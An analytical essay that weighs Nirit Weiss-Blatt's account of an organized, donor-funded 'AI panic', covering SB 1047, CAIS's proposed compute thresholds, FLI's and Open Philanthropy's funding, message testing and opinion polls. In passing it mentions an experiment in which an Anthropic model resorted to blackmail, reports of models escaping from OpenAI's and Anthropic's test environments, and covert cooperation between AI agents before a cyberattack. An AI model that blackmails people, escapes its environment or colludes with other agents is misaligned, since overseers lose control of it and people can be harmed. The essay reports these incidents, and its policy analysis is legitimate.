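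The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them if they didn't and serious harm resulted. It covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 operations to train. Critics, including academics and the founders of small companies, said it would stifle research and open-source development. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

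Weiss-Blatt reports that Newsom wanted evidence-based, workable regulation. He did, but he also complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection is nearly the opposite of saying that the danger was invented. She then fits the bill into a pattern in which doomers frighten people, win support for strict rules, and leave those who listened to regret it. The bill doesn't fit the last step, because Newsom vetoed it and nobody in California had to live under it.

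### Did CAIS propose to ban open models?

Weiss-Blatt's most specific charge about policy is that CAIS "proposed to ban open-source models trained beyond 10^23 FLOPs". A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and developers use the total number performed in training as a rough measure of how much computing went into a model. She adds that the rule would have banned Llama 2, a model whose weights (trained parameters) Meta let anyone download.

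The charge goes back to comments that CAIS sent in 2023 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The blogger 1a3orn quoted them in a January 2024 post, which Ben's Bites (2024) reproduced. CAIS proposed special rules for "powerful AI systems". A system could qualify by taking 10^23 operations to train, roughly as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), by having 80 billion parameters, or by scoring above 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The training threshold would change over time to account for better algorithms, which 1a3orn took to mean that it would fall.

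Weiss-Blatt takes the word "ban" from the blogger 1a3orn, who wrote that the requirements "would effectively ban open-sourcing" such systems, but she leaves out "effectively". Her sentence about Llama 2 is also nearly the same as 1a3orn's.

CAIS's own description was quite different. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12*, it said that its submission supported a licensing system, and that open-source developers "would likely be unaffected" because current proposals covered only a handful of frontier systems such as GPT-4. This is hard to square with a threshold at the level of GPT-3. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and trained on two trillion tokens, which gives

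6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23,

or more than eight times the limit. The model wasn't out yet when CAIS filed its comments, but Meta released it within weeks.

The newsletter also says that companies might have to strengthen their information security before training a frontier model. A developer who must guard a model's weights against theft can hardly post them online. So I think 1a3orn's reading is fair. CAIS asked for licenses, but a license on those terms could well have amounted to a ban on open models above the threshold. Weiss-Blatt presents the proposal's likely effect as the proposal itself, but CAIS's assurance to open-source developers was more misleading.

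She does not mention that CAIS then backed SB 1047, a much narrower rule. Its threshold was a thousand times higher, and Llama 2 fell far below it.

### "The AI Doc" and his views since

In her April 2026 review of the documentary *The AI Doc*, Weiss-Blatt names Hendrycks among its "AI doomer figures", along with Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture. She accuses the directors, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, of false balance, or treating a baseless position as equal to a well-supported one. She argues that viewers deserved to know what the interviewees had said elsewhere, such as Yudkowsky's call to be willing to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike.

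She gives that background for several of them but not for Hendrycks, who appears only in the list. None of the three false or misleading claims she sets out to correct is his. They concern an experiment in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail, the comparison of AI rules with rules for selling sandwiches, and the water use of data centers.

She illustrates false balance by pairing the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li with Yudkowsky, whom she calls the author of "a Harry Potter fanfic". The contrast would not work with Hendrycks, who has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and does machine-learning research. Whether he is a doomer depends on which of her definitions one uses. He fits the ordinary sense of the word because he puts the odds of doom at 80 percent. He may not meet the stricter test in her *Playbook*, since neither year-end review quotes him claiming to be one of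 the few who can stop the AI.

He has since publicly emphasized both research and policy. On the Center for AI Safety's website, he says that preventing extreme risks "requires more than just technical work" and that CAIS works with academics, governments, companies and the public. He also co-writes its *AI Safety Newsletter*. The newsletter's headlines in August and September 2026 were about models escaping from OpenAI and Anthropic, covert cooperation between AI agents before a cyberattack, and AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. Outsiders can investigate incidents like these, unlike his forecast.

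## How does the statement fit into her account of an organized "AI panic"?

When CAIS published the statement, the panic Weiss-Blatt describes was more than three months old, and most of its famous episodes had already happened. Her Techdirt review of the year gives few dates, but most of them are in the footnotes to the 2024 paper she wrote with colleagues.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 February | Kevin Roose describes his conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in the New York Times |
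| March | Tristan Harris gives his "AI Dilemma" talk |
| 22 March | FLI publishes the pause letter |
| 24 March | Harris, Aza Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari warn in the New York Times of an "alien intelligence" |
| 29 March | Eliezer Yudkowsky calls in Time for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs |
| 13 April | The entrepreneur Ian Hogarth warns of "God-like AI" in the Financial Times |
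| 28 April | Michael Cuenco demands an indefinite ban in the magazine Compact |
| 9 May | Zvi Mowshowitz writes in the Telegraph that people could "starve, boil or freeze" |
| 30 May | CAIS publishes the statement |
| 31 May | Dan Hendrycks's essay appears in Time |
| 12 June | Time's cover reads "The End of Humanity" |
| Autumn | FLI's Max Tegmark takes part in the US Senate's AI Insight Forum |

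She calls Roose's article a turning point. The chatbot, Sydney, had told him to leave his wife. Until then, she writes, reporters had mostly discussed copyright and cheating students, and had been skeptical in 2022 when a Google engineer declared a chatbot sentient. Afterward, they competed for the most alarming headline. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, called Roose's article one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history.

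Weiss-Blatt attacked Harris's talk at length in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, complaining that it cited a survey with "dubious" statistics three times. In her 2024 review, she lists the talk among the key moments summarized in her 2023 review, but the earlier review doesn't mention it. She ends the 2023 sequence with invitations to address lawmakers. She reports Tegmark's appearance at the Senate forum and, without giving a date, Connor Leahy's proposal at the House of Lords for a global "kill switch" for AI.

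### From donors to lawmakers

Weiss-Blatt attributes this chronology to what she calls a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine". In her account, wealthy donors, mostly from effective altruism, fund organizations that work on existential risk. These organizations issue warnings, including the two open letters. Journalists repeat the warnings because frightening stories attract readers. Lawmakers then respond to the alarm and take advice from the people who raised it.

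Her own turning point, the Sydney story, doesn't fit the first step, because no donor paid for it. Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that behaved strangely, and a reporter wrote about it. On the same day, five weeks before the first open letter, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in an essay about the chatbot that people needed to panic.

Her claim that the letters set off a flood of opinion pieces doesn't hold for the CAIS statement, because most of her examples appeared before it. She had already quoted one of them, Yudkowsky's article, in her *Playbook* on Techdirt on 14 April. She says "these statements" set off the flood, and she may mean the triumphant remarks by Robert Wiblin and Tegmark that she quotes just before, but both men made those on 30 May, the same day as the statement. The 2024 paper attaches a nearly identical sentence to an article Tegmark published on 25 April and gives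 Mowshowitz's piece of 9 May as the example, which is at least a possible order.

Her case is stronger for the pause letter. Yudkowsky wrote his article because he thought the letter did not go far enough, and a day later the Wall Street Journal columnist Peggy Noonan also asked for a longer pause. She can attribute much less to the CAIS statement. Even Time's cover was probably under way before the statement came out, since an article from that issue, cited by Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues, went online the day after.

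The British government is the best example of lawmakers whom the warnings may have influenced. Rishi Sunak responded to the statement at once, and on 18 June his government put Hogarth in charge of its new AI taskforce. Hogarth was already prominent, since his column had been the most-read story in the Financial Times on the day it appeared, but the statement may have made his appointment easier. Kayser-Bril adds that official papers on AI risk from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 never mention the collapse of society. Officials' concerns did change, but the release of ChatGPT could explain that just as well as the open letters.

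Other examples in the 2024 paper suggest influences other than the letters. The US State Department commissioned a report on catastrophic AI risk in November 2022, before the panic began. In mid-May 2023, two weeks before the statement, Senator John Kennedy suggested at a hearing that lawmakers should assume AI wants to kill us. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited spam, fraud and harassment when they wrote to Meta about its open model in June. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues count nearly 600 state bills on AI by April 2024, but that total includes every kind of AI bill, so it can't show how many lawmakers feared extinction.

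Donors also had a way to influence lawmakers without going through the press. According to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Open Philanthropy was paying for staff members in all three Senate offices that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had chosen to look into AI. This is stronger evidence of donor influence than any newspaper headline, because the staff members worked where senators were considering the rules. It also makes the open letters less important to the story, since a donor with staff in those offices has less need of press coverage.

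### Who paid for the pause letter?

In her 2023 review, Weiss-Blatt writes that Elon Musk supplied "nearly 90%" of FLI's funds. The figure evidently comes from her *Playbook*, where she reports that the Musk Foundation gave 3.5 million of FLI's 4 million euros in 2021. That is 87.5 percent, so her arithmetic is sound, but the figure covers only that year.

It also leaves out by far the largest gift FLI has reported. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute a huge quantity of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. FLI converted it into about $665 million with the help of FTX and its sister company, Alameda Research. Musk's two known gifts, the 2021 money and $10 million in 2015, total about 2 percent of that.

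Weiss-Blatt corrected the record fairly quickly. Politico reported on the donation in March 2024, and by May she and her colleagues had written that Musk was the main funder only until 2021. Her Techdirt review of 2024 describes FLI as "a $674-million organization".

The correction changes her argument more than she acknowledges. An organization that depends on yearly gifts has to keep its donors content, but Buterin's gift could have covered FLI's 2021 budget for more than a century. By the time of the pause letter, FLI no longer needed Musk's money, so his funding does little to explain why it published the letter. FLI had also become a major donor itself, so anyone tracing the funding in 2023 would learn more from its grants than from its donors. It set up a foundation to help start three to five new organizations a year, and it gave Harris's Center for Humane Technology $500,000.

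### From half a billion to $1.6 billion

Her total for spending across the whole field tripled in a year. In December 2023 she put effective altruism's spending on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014. The figure came from public grant records, mainly Open Philanthropy's, with smaller amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. It excluded work on present-day problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs. The psychologist Steven Pinker calculated that the same money could have saved 100,000 people from malaria, or one for every $5,000.

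A later count came to $883 million. In a post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* preserves, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that both totals had omitted FLI's $665 million. She then raised her figure for Open Philanthropy from $735 million to $780 million. In millions of dollars, this gives

883 − 735 + 780 + 665 = 1,593,

which is evidently the $1.6 billion in her 2024 review. Open Philanthropy accounts for 49 percent of it, Buterin's gift for 42 percent, and all the other donors together for 9 percent.

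The increase therefore mostly reflects better bookkeeping. About $665 million of the extra $1.1 billion had been given in 2021, before the panic started. The total also combines grants that Open Philanthropy awarded over many years with the full value of one gift to FLI, whether or not FLI has spent it. Part of the Open Philanthropy money comes from programs for "global catastrophic risks", which do not name AI, though Weiss-Blatt maintains that they support the same groups. Much of the total presumably paid for technical research, not for warnings. It is a fair estimate of how much money the movement has devoted to AI risk, but far too high as an estimate of spending on spreading panic.

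These sums may soon look small compared with new donations. Pirate Wires (2026), an outlet hostile to effective altruism, expects well over $100 billion to become available for philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public and their shares sell above recent valuations. Many of the new donors would be people who built the companies' AI systems.

### Message testing

Weiss-Blatt's most direct evidence of organization is in two October 2023 posts called "The AI Panic Campaign". Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarizes them. Two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, ran surveys to find out which descriptions of AI best convinced people that it could wipe out humanity. They broke the answers down by age, gender and politics, and found, for example, that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent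 AI" with Democrats. The groups then sent governments proposals to restrict AI training, and hoped to influence the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host.

The Campaign for AI Safety is a different organization from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The posts, as Ben's Bites summarizes them, are not evidence that CAIS tested the wording of its statement on the public. CAIS had written the statement for experts to sign.

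In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt generalizes from these posts, writing that AI safety organizations "constantly" study how to aim extinction messages at different groups. She finds this sinister, but as someone who used to work in public relations, she will know that companies and political campaigns of every kind test their messages. A campaigner can test how well a slogan persuades people and still believe all of it. The practice would be damning if the groups had chosen claims they knew to be false, but the summary gives no example of that.

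### Coordination or shared belief?

Weiss-Blatt favors a plan as the explanation for why people in the movement say the same thing, rather than their simply having come to the same conclusion. She writes that the movement is "top-down", not grassroots.

Some of her evidence is hard to explain except as coordination. Weiss-Blatt reported in April 2026 that FLI's $500,000 grant to Harris's center was partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups that work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy gave about $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, two YouTube channels that she accuses of spreading prophecies of doom. Open Philanthropy is also the largest donor to the Tarbell Center, which runs a fellowship for journalists, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer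 described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.

Most of these examples show donors and organizers helping people to speak, not telling them what to think. The Berkeley fellows, for instance, could meet their quota with videos about automation at work. The *Bait-and-Switch* article also contains evidence against the idea that somebody manufactured the belief. In it, she uses old forum posts to argue that effective altruists recruited people with talk of global poverty while their leaders cared more about AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other causes mattered mainly because they brought people to "the actual plot". The blogger Scott Alexander advised in 2015 that supporters should be "kind of quiet" about AI risk in public. If she is right, the movement was not fully candid with its recruits.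 But people who play down an unpopular belief for a decade presumably hold it, and these people held it years before it could bring them publicity.

Weiss-Blatt supplies another counterexample in her December 2025 article on Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All". She describes it as a loose group of volunteers without the billionaires' money that supports much of the field, so the most extreme rhetoric can arise without a donor. She might answer that the volunteers learned it from groups that do have donors. The article argues roughly this when it blames "doomer rhetoric" for radicalizing one of the founders. But in that case the ideas themselves persuade people, and they would spread without a plan.

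The two explanations are also compatible, because people who already agree look for one another, apply to the same funders and settle on the same phrases. The money probably made the movement larger, better staffed and more visible. It explains less about the content of the warnings, and least about the statement, whose most important signatories did not depend on these donors for their careers.

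### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited her research in a post on X to argue that donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune). He spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. As proof of its success, he pointed to polls in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

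Open Philanthropy answered that AI could accelerate science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". It called its work thoughtful and nonpartisan. This is a reasonable defense of its motives, but in it Open Philanthropy did not dispute the sums or say how much influence they bought.

Roytburg notes that Weiss-Blatt's map of the field shows hundreds of separate organizations, which share a language but do not necessarily coordinate. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told her that most people's fears, which are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, are "not the ones the billionaires talk about".

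That is a serious problem for Sacks, because if $1 billion of propaganda about extinction had turned Americans against AI, extinction should be high among their complaints. His comparison with China doesn't help him either, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, and he did nothing to separate those causes from the donations. Weiss-Blatt made a narrower claim, that the extinction movement had taken over the AI industry, media coverage and regulation in 2023. She could be right about all three even if the general public hadn't changed its mind.

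### Did the backlash come?

At the end of 2023 Weiss-Blatt predicted that the campaign "may backfire" in 2024. A year later she judged that it had, writing that the panic "reached a peak and then fell down". She pointed to the veto of SB 1047, a House task force that found little evidence for restricting open models, and Trump's choice of technology advisers. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the EU's AI Act, admitted that the regulatory bar had perhaps "been set too high".

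This was a good forecast of what governments would do, and it held through 2025, when the new administration sided with the industry. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* Her explanation is less convincing. She thinks that exaggerated warnings lead to bad rules, and that the people who listened then regret it. But governments can lose interest in a danger without finding out that it was exaggerated. Mazzini was worried about legal certainty for companies, and Trump's victory in 2024 had little to do with whether AI would kill everyone.

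In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person was shown four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. This suggests that warning about extinction is a poor way to get people to sign a petition, but it doesn't mean that nobody found extinction worrying, because the method forces people to rank the messages. In other polls that the paper cites, around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

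The same paper, written by people who take existential risk seriously and want to mobilize the public, says the CAIS statement was apparently the most successful effort of its kind at winning attention. But it reports little strong evidence that the statement made people more interested in regulating AI. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" hardly moved until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

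Neuroscience News reports that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people, in experiments published in April 2025, according to SciTechDaily. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, so Weiss-Blatt is right that such coverage has an effect. But readers remained much more concerned about immediate harms, and the catastrophe headlines did not reduce that concern. This counts against the common complaint, which she and her colleagues repeat, that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems.

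Reletter's listing of Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, *AI PANIC*, includes a 2026 issue on a study of which AI harms will mobilize the public. In that issue, she writes that years of extinction narratives "failed to resonate". That fits her picture of a movement run from the top, but it weakens one step in her account of 2023. She and her colleagues had argued that politicians feel more pressure to act as panic spreads through the media. If the public was never much moved, the pressure must have come from somewhere else, such as lobbyists, funded staff or the experts themselves.

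Message testing continues, but the recommended story no longer starts with extinction. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then describing the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment, and bringing up catastrophe only at the end.

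By the autumn of 2026, the public mood was clearly not what she had forecast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), a survey released on 8 October, weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, found that large majorities wanted the government to act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Trump still opposed a slowdown, citing competition with China, and 67 percent disapproved of how he was handling AI.

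These answers don't show that the extinction warnings had finally worked. A person can want humans to stay in control of AI without expecting it to kill everyone. About as many respondents wanted the government to protect workers, and Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.
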